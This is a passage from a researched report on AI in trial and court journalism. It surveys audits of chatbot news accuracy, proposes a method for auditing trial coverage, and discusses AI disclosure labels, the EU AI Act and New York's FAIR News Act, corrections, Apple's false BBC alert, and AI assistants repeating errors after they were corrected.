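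Which count is better depends on the purpose. If a rumour accuses someone of a crime, a chatbot that refuses to discuss it is much safer for that person than one that repeats it, but neither chatbot helps a reporter find out whether the rumour is true.

Each chatbot's score rests on only 30 answers, from ten claims tested with three prompts each. Claude's 10 per cent and Gemini's 17 per cent, as reported by Euronews (2025), therefore correspond to three and five false answers. Gemini had the second-best score in this audit, months after coming last in the EBU study. The results don't conflict, because NewsGuard counted repeated falsehoods, while most of Gemini's problems in the EBU study were missing or misleading sources.

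In January 2026 NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims and found that they repeated falsehoods more than 28 per cent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The drop from 35 per cent may be due to better models or to a different set of claims. The public page for NewsGuard's most recent audit, in May 2026, lists the chatbots but gives no rate.

A reporter summarising a hearing doesn't write malicious prompts, so these rates can't predict errors in an ordinary script. The leading prompts are more relevant, because a reporter can easily include a false premise in a question by accident.

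### Audits of chatbots in 2026

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and, for comparison, four search engines. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. For each story, one question was neutral and one assumed the story was true.

In about three-quarters of cases, the chatbots debunked the false story. An answer counted as a debunk if it opened correctly, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. Its answer attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

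For the comparison with search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did nothing to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so a single accurate link was enough to pass. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than the chatbots, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

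This is good evidence that a chatbot can be a reasonable place to start checking a rumour. It doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a reporter, because the chatbot was compared with a page of links rather than a news story.

Most auditors ask each question only once, which hides how much a chatbot's answers vary. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The second mistake could easily distort legal coverage, because Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts.

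A separate analysis by Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published a fact check about it. The analysis collects examples and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but no second edition covering 2026 models appears to have come out. Time is one obstacle, since its journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

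### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The four main audits sampled different things and counted different failures.

| Audit | Sample | What counts as a failure | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, spring 2025 | Assistants' answers to common news questions | At least one significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% | None |
| Russell and colleagues, summer 2025 | Newspaper articles that a detector labelled AI-generated | At least one hallucinated claim | 41% | 5% of human-labelled articles |
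| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Chatbots' answers about ten false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% | None |
| NPR, July 2026 | Chatbots' answers about 15 false stories | Not fully debunking the story | About 25% | Search results, on a narrower measure |

The EBU's 45 per cent and the newspapers' 41 per cent are hard to compare because an assistant's answer goes straight to the user, while an editor may have corrected a newspaper article before anyone read it. The newspaper figure also excludes missing links, the largest problem in the EBU's figure. The EBU's 17 per cent rate for significant factual mistakes alone is more comparable, but it still comes from shorter texts, different subjects and different judges.

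The fall from 45 per cent in the first row to 25 per cent in the last also does not show that AI improved between 2025 and 2026. Showing that would require an audit that repeats the same questions and criteria on new models. The BBC's two rounds came close, but they ended in June 2025.

### An audit of trial coverage

No published audit appears to give an error rate for trial coverage. The newspaper study reports how often AI wrote about crime and the law, but not how often those articles were wrong. The TikTok litigation study used a legal dispute, but tested 40 research answers rather than published news. An audit of trial coverage could use methods from all of these studies.

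The audit should select trials from court calendars, not from news sites. A sample of already famous trials would leave out the county courts, where search tools have the least material. For each trial, the auditors would choose four moments: the charge or opening statements, a day of testimony, a ruling and the verdict. For each moment, they would find one AI-assisted report and one written without AI, preferably from outlets of similar size. Both reports would cover the same event, which removes the main weakness of the newspaper comparison.

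The hardest part would be finding out which reports used AI. A detector can recognise AI prose, but not the use of an AI transcript in a human-written story. Newsroom logs would be more reliable, although newsrooms willing to share them are probably more careful than average. The auditors could use logs where they have them and a detector elsewhere, and publish the two sets of results separately.

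The error categories should follow the ways in which trial reports go wrong. The EBU published a toolkit with a detailed list of assistants' errors, which would be a useful starting point. A version for trials might look like this, using the pension-fund case:

| Category | Example | What the judges check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or role | The report names the auditor as the defendant | Charging document |
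| Figure | The report turns an alleged theft of $2 million into a fine of $2 million | Filing or judgment |
| Quotation | A paraphrase appears in quotation marks | Recording or certified transcript |
| Lost attribution | "The treasurer approved the transfers" | Testimony or filing |
| Wrong claim status | "The judge found" introduces a lawyer's argument, or "allegedly" follows a conviction | Signed order or verdict form |
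| Missing response | The report omits the treasurer's denial | Defence filings and testimony |
| Outdated fact | "Faces charges" appears after the court has dismissed them | Docket on the day of publication |
| Untraceable source | The linked page doesn't contain the claim | The linked page |

Two people who know court procedure should review each report independently, with bylines, AI labels and the outlet's name removed, and a third should settle disagreements. The reviewers would record each error once, under the category that best describes it, and call it serious if it could change what the audience believes a person did or a court decided. They need to check reports against the court record itself, because specialist legal outlets misreported the Musk verdict.

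The sample size depends on the difference the audit has to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of human reports and 20 per cent of AI-assisted ones contain a serious error. The audit needs about 200 reports of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But reports on the same trial tend to share mistakes, so they provide less information than reports on separate trials. With four reports of each kind per trial and a correlation of 0.1 between reports on the same trial, a standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (3 × 0.1), or 1.3. The audit would then need about 260 reports of each kind, from 65 trials. Detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 10 per cent would take more than twice as many.

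If two judges each spend two hours on each of 520 reports, the judging takes 2,080 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. That is a lot of work for a university department but little compared with the EBU's study, which used 271 journalists.

The audit should test AI assistants separately, because they have no published articles to sample. At each of the four moments, the auditors could ask every assistant the same few questions, such as "What has the court decided so far?", and repeat them over several days, as Full Fact did. They should save each answer with the date, the model version and whether web search was on. Repeating the test a year later, on new trials chosen in the same way, would show whether newer models do better.

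Even this audit would be too small to measure how often the worst errors occur. If none of the 260 AI-assisted reports accused the wrong person of a crime, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, an outlet that publishes ten trial reports a day would make a false accusation about once every ten days.

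## Telling the audience that AI was used

Russell and colleagues found that newspapers rarely tell readers when they publish AI-written articles. An outlet that wants to disclose its use of AI has to decide which uses to mention, where to put the notice and how much to explain.

### Which uses to disclose

Labelling every use of AI would achieve little. If the label covered transcription and grammar checks, it would appear on a large share of stories, and readers would probably learn to ignore it.

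The BBC decides when to disclose AI use mainly by the risk of misleading people. According to the broadcasting trade publication IBC, it labels AI wherever audiences might feel misled, such as when a programme replaces a contributor's face to keep them anonymous. The BBC's *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence* adds that news and factual programmes also disclose behind-the-scenes uses that significantly affect the content, such as translating articles. The BBC's advice to staff distinguishes direct disclosure, such as a note on an image, from indirect disclosure, such as a line in the credits or the website's terms and conditions. Staff must disclose directly if the AI could materially mislead the audience.

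The news agency AP emphasizes human review of AI output. When it began experimenting with AI translations into Spanish, every translation started from an AP journalist's story and went through an AP editor, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. AP revised its rules in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which relies on a report by the site Digwatch, journalists may now use AI for early research, transcription, translation, headlines and summaries of documents and stories. A journalist must review all AI output, and AI may not replace fact-checking or verifying sources.

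Review and disclosure protect the audience in different ways. An AI summary of an 80-page brief may well be accurate if an editor has checked it, but readers may still assume that the reporter read all 80 pages. Ars Technica avoids this problem by prohibiting the use of AI to extract or summarise what named sources say, which leaves much less to disclose.

For coverage of a trial, a reasonable test is whether readers would judge the report differently if they knew how the outlet had made it. They have no reason to do so if AI found a page of a filing and the reporter then read the page. They have good reason if AI wrote the account of a hearing that nobody from the outlet attended. Applied to the uses described so far, the test gives roughly these results:

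| Use of AI | Suitable notice |
|---|---|
| Spell-checking, or finding documents that the reporter then read | A general policy page |
| A transcript that nobody could compare with the recording | In the sentence that relies on it: "according to an unverified AI transcript" |
| A translation of testimony | Beside the quotation, saying whether a translator checked it |
| A draft or summary | At the top of the story |
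| A synthetic voice | Spoken at the start |
| A generated picture of a courtroom | On the picture itself, so that the notice stays there when somebody copies it |

### What to put in a label

On 9 June 2026 the aggregation site Hoodline published a story labelled "AI Assisted" about a New York bill on AI in the news. *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026) said the bill would require a human editor to review AI material before publication, require newsrooms to tell their staff about AI tools, and keep confidential sources out of AI systems. Earlier versions of the bill contained such provisions, but the legislature had removed all of them before passing it.

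The label was accurate but almost useless. Readers could not tell whether AI had written the story, searched for sources or corrected the spelling, or whether anyone had opened the bill. They also could not conclude that AI had caused the mistakes, because Hoodline cites TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, which carries no AI label and also lists the protection for sources.

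The Indiana Lawyer's notice is better, since it at least mentions that an editor reviewed the summaries. But "reviewed" could mean a comparison with the full opinion or a quick read for typing errors. The BBC, which is trying out a label on live football coverage, says its labels will explain what the human did and what the AI did. For a summary of a hearing in the pension-fund case, such a label might read:

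> AI drafted this summary from the court's recording of Tuesday's hearing. [Name], our courts editor, checked every name, figure, quotation and allegation against the recording and the charging document, and approved this version at 6.40 pm. Readers can report errors to the corrections desk.

A podcast could open with a shorter version: "AI drafted this report from the court's recording, and our courts editor checked it against the recording." That takes about seven seconds to read aloud, and the full notice can go in the episode description.

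The editor's name gives readers someone to hold to account, and the list of documents lets them judge how good the check was. An editor who had compared the draft only with other news reports would have to disclose that, which would be a useful warning after a verdict like the one in the Musk case. The time matters because the label covers only the version that was checked.

The label is a factual claim and can be false. If the publishing software adds "checked by our courts editor" to every summary, the label will appear even when the editor is ill and has not checked it. The person who did the check should therefore fill in the label after the last edit, and the label should have its own row on the claim sheet.

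### Labels and trust

In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, a US organisation that trains journalists, about 94 per cent of respondents wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The respondents came from the audiences of participating newsrooms, so they were probably more interested in journalism than most people. A Trusting News report from 2025, cited in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), found that more than 60 per cent thought news organisations should use AI only if they had clear ethical guidelines.

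When outlets disclose that they used AI, people tend to trust the news less. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "False". It arose largely because participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

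Toff and Simon (2024), in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, showed Americans real AI-generated news articles and found a similar loss of trust when the articles were labelled, although participants did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The loss was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article listed the sources the AI had used.

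Readers can want AI use to be disclosed and still trust a story less when it is, because they may want to know about AI in order to discount the story. An outlet that carefully checks and labels its AI drafts will therefore lose some trust, even though an outlet that publishes unchecked drafts without a label will lose none until somebody notices.

The two studies suggest that an outlet can reduce the loss by naming its sources and describing the human check, as the model label does. This is a guess for court reporting, because neither study used trial coverage. People have also had much more experience with AI since the studies, which may have changed how they react.

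A label may also do little to protect people from a false statement. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the messages were. Policy arguments differ from court reports, and Altay and Gilardi did find that labels affected perceived accuracy. Still, an outlet should not assume that an "AI-generated" label will make readers disbelieve a sentence such as "The judge found that the treasurer took the money".

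### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

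The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these terms. The guidelines are meant to help national authorities apply the law consistently, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

The rule covers reports of trials and of most technical disputes, because matters of public interest include the administration of justice, law enforcement and scientific developments that may be the subject of public debate. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. One example in the guidelines is an AI summary on a newspaper's website of a human-written article about a town council's decision.

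The rule does not cover news summaries that a chatbot writes for the one person who asked, including the answers that the EBU and BBC study found so unreliable. Makers of chatbots have separate duties, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI. A briefing like the Washington Post's personal podcast is harder to classify, because each version has a single listener but the publisher sends versions to many people. It is also audio, while this part of Article 50(4) is about text.

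Outlets outside the EU have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will receive and use what their AI produces. A US site that rewrites trial reports with AI for readers in Ireland would probably have to comply, but a platform that only hosts other people's AI text would not. A separate rule on deepfakes covers realistic AI imitations of a real judge or defendant in video or audio. Such an imitation has to be labelled even if an editor has reviewed it.

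#### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone who knows the subject and can exercise professional judgement. This includes, at a minimum, checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible person, such as an editor-in-chief, has the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, including the trustworthiness of its sources, and uses that power in practice.

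Spell-checking, quick approvals, automated checks and written policies that nobody applies are not enough. The guidelines give the example of articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a person superficially checks their grammar. A newsroom that relied on an AI checker this way would have to label its stories.

The exception no longer applies if AI substantively modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after the editor has approved it. If a producer has a model shorten an approved trial report, for example, the outlet has to label the new version or have someone review it again. The same probably applies to an AI summary that the website adds above the approved story, because the summary supplements the text.

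Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. A person, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it. The outlet should publish the responsible party's name and contact details, and may put them in its website's terms and conditions. But it can't put the AI notice there, because readers could easily miss it. The notice has to be easy to notice and understand, and it has to appear no later than when readers first see the text.

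Media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes to show that they qualify for the exception. The Act also lets organisations demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, once the authorities have assessed the code as adequate. The Commission expects such a code to help publishers that are not media companies and have no professional standards to rely on. A completed claim sheet, with the checker's name and the time of approval, would be good evidence for either kind of publisher.

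#### What readers can conclude

The labelling exception rewards outlets for checking their drafts, which is what coverage of disputes needs most. Because labels reduce trust, editors have a commercial reason to do the checking and avoid the label. For the same reason, an outlet might claim a review that barely took place, and readers have no way to tell.

In the EU, an article written entirely by AI may therefore carry no label if somebody checked it. Readers also can't tell from a label whether an article was checked, because an outlet may choose to label one that was. Even a check that meets the standard can miss an error. After the Musk verdict, for example, a comparison with legal news sites could have missed one.

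### New York's FAIR News Act

In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, the bill that Hoodline had misdescribed. The Senate voted 53–7 and the Assembly 130–1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) applies to news that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" and that people can access in New York. The outlet would have to put a conspicuous notice at the top of the page, image or video, or read one aloud at the start of an audio programme. Its definition of "news media" includes newsletters, websites and podcasts, so a one-person trial podcast would have the same duty as a national broadcaster.

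The state's attorney general would enforce the law. A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and could order an outlet to stop violating the law even if nobody had been harmed. The fine for one unlabelled story would be trivial for a large publisher, but a site that publishes AI rewrites in bulk could owe nearly $5 million for 1,000 unlabelled stories if the court treated each one as a separate offence.

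The bill's one exception is for content eligible for copyright registration. US copyright protects human authorship, and federal guidance allows it for works that contain AI-generated material if a person contributed enough. *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that whether a person contributed enough has to be decided case by case, so a newsroom might face a copyright question with every story.

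For accuracy, the larger problem is that the exception depends on who chose the words, not on whether anyone checked them. An editor who rewrites an AI draft for style may well make it eligible for copyright without looking at a single court document. One who compares every claim with the record and finds nothing to change has contributed no wording, so the outlet would probably need a label. In the EU the results are close to the reverse, as long as someone holds editorial responsibility:

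| How the outlet made its trial report | Label in the EU? | Label under the New York bill? |
|---|---|---|
| AI transcribed the hearing, and a reporter wrote the story | No | No |
| AI drafted it, and an editor checked every claim but changed little | No | Probably |
| AI drafted it, and an editor rewrote it for style without checking the facts | Yes | Probably not |
| A reporter wrote it, an editor approved it, and AI then rewrote it | Yes | Depends on how much of the reporter's wording survives |
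| AI drafted it, and nobody reviewed it | Yes | Yes |

#### What the legislature removed

The original bill, on the New York State Senate's website, went much further. A person with the power to reject or change AI material would have had to review it before publication, and the outlet would still have had to label it. Employers would have had to tell staff when and how they used AI to create content, including transcripts. They would also have needed journalists' consent before letting anyone train AI on the journalists' work, and could not have used AI to replace staff or cut their hours. The bill would also have required safeguards for confidential sources.

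The final version kept only the labelling rule and its enforcement. It dropped the human review requirement, which was the provision most likely to have prevented errors, so an outlet could comply by publishing unchecked AI drafts with a notice on top.

The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, makes the bill sound broader than it is. It says news organisations must "fully disclose to the public when they use generative AI" to create news, but the bill covers only news substantially created with AI and has the copyright exception. The Post-Journal printed the same sentence without attributing it to the sponsors, although its article does mention the exception.

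#### Whether the governor has signed it

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no report that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed or vetoed the bill. She has until 31 December, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. If she signs it, it will take effect 60 days later.

The Post-Journal predicted in June that Hochul was likely to sign the FAIR News Act, and noted her support for a law on AI performers in advertisements. Since then she has vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported the veto on 23 November, among decisions on 61 bills. The two bills are easy to confuse, so a summary could wrongly report that she had vetoed the FAIR News Act.

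Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that two lawmakers introduced the accuracy bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including both of them. Hochul objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and might conflict with free-speech protections, partly because it would also have covered fiction and art. That objection applies less directly to the FAIR News Act, which covers news and entertainment programming, but a governor worried about compelled warnings has an obvious reason to hesitate about the Act.

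### The case for and against compulsory labels

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that voluntary policies are too weak. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and don't have to follow them. Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, which supports this argument. The experiments on trust add another. If readers trust an outlet less when it discloses AI use, requiring every outlet to disclose it removes the advantage of staying silent.

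Senator Patricia Fahy, the bill's sponsor, told the Senate that soon after the bill was introduced in July 2025, an AI-generated story appeared saying it had passed. The site listed no directors and gave no source. If Fahy is right that AI wrote the story, it is a clear case of wrong claim status, but it does little to support the case for labels. A notice at the top would not have corrected the error, and anonymous sites are among the least likely to obey a labeling rule.

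The main objection to requiring disclosure is that the First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. AEI's *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* argues that courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press considers New York's law on AI performers in advertising a weak precedent, because advertising has less protection than journalism.

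Requiring a news outlet to label how a story was produced is a smaller intrusion than requiring it to print a politician's reply. But the bill's findings weaken that defence, because they include an interest in preserving "human news work" as well as in accuracy. Rottman argues that making journalists disclose their use of AI in particular forces them to take a side in a public controversy.

Rottman also warns that courts could halt publication of unlabelled material. The bill allows orders against violations, so an outlet could presumably keep a story online by adding the notice. The attorney general's power to issue subpoenas seems a more serious problem for trial coverage. Proving that AI "substantially" wrote a story could require drafts, prompts and notes, and the attorney general's office is a party in cases that reporters cover. FIRE, a free-expression group, makes the related argument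 that the law could discourage criticism of the officials who enforce it.

The bill does not define "substantially." Fahy said during the debate that spell-checking would not count, but Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asks whether research with a language model would. The R Street Institute expects that nervous editors would either label everything or give up AI, and that small outlets would suffer most because they can't afford lawyers. Transcription is probably not at risk, since a story that a reporter writes from an AI transcript is still the reporter's work and eligible for copyright. Blanket labelling is a more realistic risk. An outlet that put the same notice on every story would be safe from fines, but its readers couldn't tell whether anyone had checked a summary against the court's recording, or even read it.

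## Correcting errors and answering for them in law

When a story wrongly accuses someone, the outlet has to correct it and may have to answer for it in court. Labeling the story as AI-assisted does not help the person accused.

### After an error comes to light

An outlet should first correct the error everywhere it appears. A false sentence in a trial report often also appears in the headline, the search-result title, the captions and the episode description. The outlet should then publish a notice explaining what it got wrong and what is right. If AI caused the mistake, the outlet should disclose that too, so that readers can judge other stories made the same way. It should also admit that nobody caught the mistake, because blaming only the AI tool sounds like an excuse.

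An error found in one story may also appear in others. If a transcript swapped two speakers, the outlet has to recheck every story that drew on it. If a tool for shortening stories has cut "prosecutors say" once, it has probably done so before, so the outlet should audit everything the tool has shortened, as CNET did with its AI-drafted stories.

Press Gazette's tracker, compiled by Tobitt, includes two more recent examples. In March 2026 The New York Times added a note to a book review after a reader pointed out that it resembled one in The Guardian. The freelance reviewer had used an AI tool that put Guardian material into the draft. The Times said it had found no problems in the reviewer's earlier work for the paper. In 2025 Business Insider learned that a contributor had lied about their identity in two essays. It investigated further and removed 38 essays in total.

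The outlet should also contact the people it misrepresented and everyone who republished the story. When the editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland concluded that quotations in an article were probably fabricated, he apologised directly to the people it had quoted. Republishers can be harder to reach. In May 2025 King Features supplied several US newspapers with a summer reading list that included books that don't exist, because a freelancer had used AI to compile it. The Chicago Sun-Times could delete the section from its electronic edition, but not from the printed copies readers already had.

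### Corrections, notes, retractions and removals

Outlets use these names loosely. The Times, for example, called its correction of the false Poilievre quotation an editors' note. But the differences affect what readers learn.

| Type | What the outlet does | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes the text and explains what was wrong | A name, figure, quotation or claim status is wrong, but the rest of the story holds | The Times replaced the false Poilievre quotation with a real one |
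| Editor's note | Explains a problem with how somebody produced the story | Readers should know about the problem, whether or not any fact was wrong | The Times disclosed the AI tool's copying in the book review |
| Retraction | Withdraws the whole story and gives the reason | The outlet no longer trusts the story's main claims | The architecture magazine Dwell withdrew an article after an investigation and apologised to readers and to the sources cited in it |
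| Silent removal | Deletes or rewrites the story without a notice | Never, if the story accuses someone | Hard to document, because it leaves no notice |

Some cases fall between these types. On 7 December 2026 the Washington Sun, which bans the use of AI to write or edit stories, announced that "a number of recent stories" had broken the ban. According to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026), the outlet took down some of the stories, updated others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content", and replaced at least one with an editor's note.

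The announcement was better than silence, but "a number of" does not specify how many stories were involved. "Suspected" implies that the outlet was not sure which passages AI had written. A breach of an AI policy also does not show whether anything in a story was false, and a reader who remembers an accusation from one of the deleted stories needs to know whether it was true.

Vague notices cause the same difficulty. The Guardian replaced an article by a suspect freelancer with a notice that it had removed the piece "for editorial standards reasons". The Mississippi Free Press put a similar notice on an opinion column, but its opinion editor also published a full explanation that AI had written the column, that the author was not who they claimed to be, and that "the mistake was mine". That explanation is a much better model for an outlet that has to withdraw a trial report.

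Removing a story can also be excessive. The Australian site Crikey took down four articles in March 2026 after their author, Jo Tarnawsky, confirmed using ChatGPT to proofread and suggest phrasing. The Saturday Paper left up another of Tarnawsky's articles and added a note about the author's "limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus". An outlet that discovers a similar breach in a trial report should check the report against the court record. If the report is accurate, adding a note is better than deleting the report, because the public can still read it and learns how it was made.

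### A model correction

Suppose an outlet's report on the pension-fund trial stated on Tuesday evening that the treasurer had stolen $2 million. A suitable correction might read:

> Correction, Wednesday 4 November 2026, 9.15 am: The treasurer of the pension fund denies stealing from it, and no court has decided whether the accusation is true. Our report of Tuesday's hearing, and its headline, wrongly presented the prosecution's accusation as fact. An AI tool removed the words "prosecutors say" when it shortened the report, and our editor did not notice. We have restored the words, checked the 12 other court reports that we shortened with this tool, and corrected one of them. We apologise to the treasurer.

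The correction opens with the accurate information, so an app that displays only the first sentence will not repeat the accusation as fact. It also avoids reprinting the false headline. It makes clear that the original story presented an accusation as fact, which "we have updated this story for clarity" would hide.

A correction should describe the AI tool's role in the error only if the outlet knows what that role was, for example from saved drafts. After Ars Technica published false quotations, the man it had misquoted and the reporter gave different explanations of how the AI had produced them. An outlet that hasn't yet found the cause can publish the rest of the correction at once and add the cause later.

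A new development in the case calls for an update rather than a correction. If the jury later convicts the treasurer, "prosecutors accuse" was still accurate when the story ran, and calling the change a correction would suggest it wasn't. Even old stories deserve an update after an acquittal, because people who search for the treasurer's name will keep finding them.

A podcast should replace the audio file and correct the episode description. Listeners who have already downloaded the episode may keep the old version, so the presenter should also read the correction at the start of the next episode.

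### Apple's false alert under the BBC's name

A correction works only if the outlet controls the text that people saw. In December 2024 some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's logo that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The iPhone's AI had condensed several BBC notifications into one. The rest of the alert, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to Class FM's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, a repost of the BBC's own report.

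The BBC had nothing of its own to correct, because its headline and article were right. According to Willison (2024), a software developer's blog post, a small Apple model probably wrote the summaries on each phone. If so, there was no central copy for the BBC to edit, and it could not have listed the phones that displayed the alert. It could only publicise the error and complain to Apple.

Willison adds that the same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". The court had ordered his arrest, but the summary reported that it had already happened. Later alerts declared Luke Littler the winner of a darts final before he had played it, and falsely reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

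In January 2025, about a month after the Mangione alert, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple said they were "temporarily unavailable" and promised improvements, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. Suspending the feature prevented new errors but did not show readers of the old alerts which ones were false.

Aggregators pose a milder version of the problem. An aggregator that copied a story at noon may not copy the correction published at three. If it rewrote the story with AI, searching for the original wording may not find the copy. The outlet should send its correction, with a link to the corrected page, to the aggregators it knows about, and search for the names in the story to find others.

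### AI assistants after a correction

An AI assistant can repeat an error, from memory or from a search, after the publisher has corrected it. No study appears to have measured how often this happens with news stories, but research on related material suggests that it can happen either way.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They wrongly called only a few dozen of 34,070 valid papers retracted. The models therefore seem to treat papers as valid by default.

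Law is a closer parallel to news because the European Union leaves the original text of a law online after publishing an official correction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, took 2,082 passages that the EU had corrected and searched for them in a public dataset used to train legal models. The dataset still had the wrong version of 95.5 per cent of them. In one directive, the uncorrected text required employers to keep records for at least one year, while the corrected text required two.

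Gracia then tested whether five models could tell the versions apart:

| What the models received | How often they chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| A question, with no documents | 55% of the answers that committed to either version |
| Both versions, unlabelled | 53% |
| Both versions, with dates and the correction labelled | 93% (99–100% for the four larger models) |

The first two results are close to guessing. The last suggests that a clear label and date can help a model choose the right text, which is encouraging for publishers. But the test was easy because the labels were right beside the passages. Gracia relied on an AI model for nearly all the judging and co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. The study also did not show that the models' wrong answers came from the datasets it examined.

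Assistants with web search can find a correction but may still not use it. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions whose answers change over time. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 70 per cent correctly with web search. The researchers then reran the questions that the two best systems had got wrong, supplying only the pages that supported the right answer. When a system then answered correctly, they put the misleading pages back. Many of the errors returned, and conflicting pages proved to be the main cause of error for these two systems.

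Suzgun and colleagues' test on BBC stories seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' results, since most of its errors came from not finding the right source. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Hu and colleagues chose facts that had changed, so the search results contained both old and new versions, as they do after a correction. Choosing the newest page does not solve this, because an aggregator may republish an old error under a new date, so Hu and colleagues included such pages in a second test.

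The best evidence on misinformation in the news comes from Full Fact. Beginning in February 2026, its staff asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Publishing the fact check often helped. For example, every model that had called a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window genuine changed its answer. But two Gemini models still presented an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

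Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the normal ChatGPT experience. Both objections are reasonable. A fact check of someone else's rumour also differs from an outlet's correction of its own story.

These results suggest some simple precautions. The outlet should keep the corrected story at its original address, because deleting it removes the corrected version while uncorrected copies stay online. It should put the word "Correction" and the date in ordinary text, not in an image. It should also fix the false sentence itself, because a search system that divides pages into passages may retrieve that sentence without the correction notice. A few days later, someone should ask the main AI assistants about the case and report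 any remaining errors.

### Defamation, report privilege and contempt

The law gives outlets further reasons to be accurate. The rules differ between countries and between US states, so what follows is only an outline.

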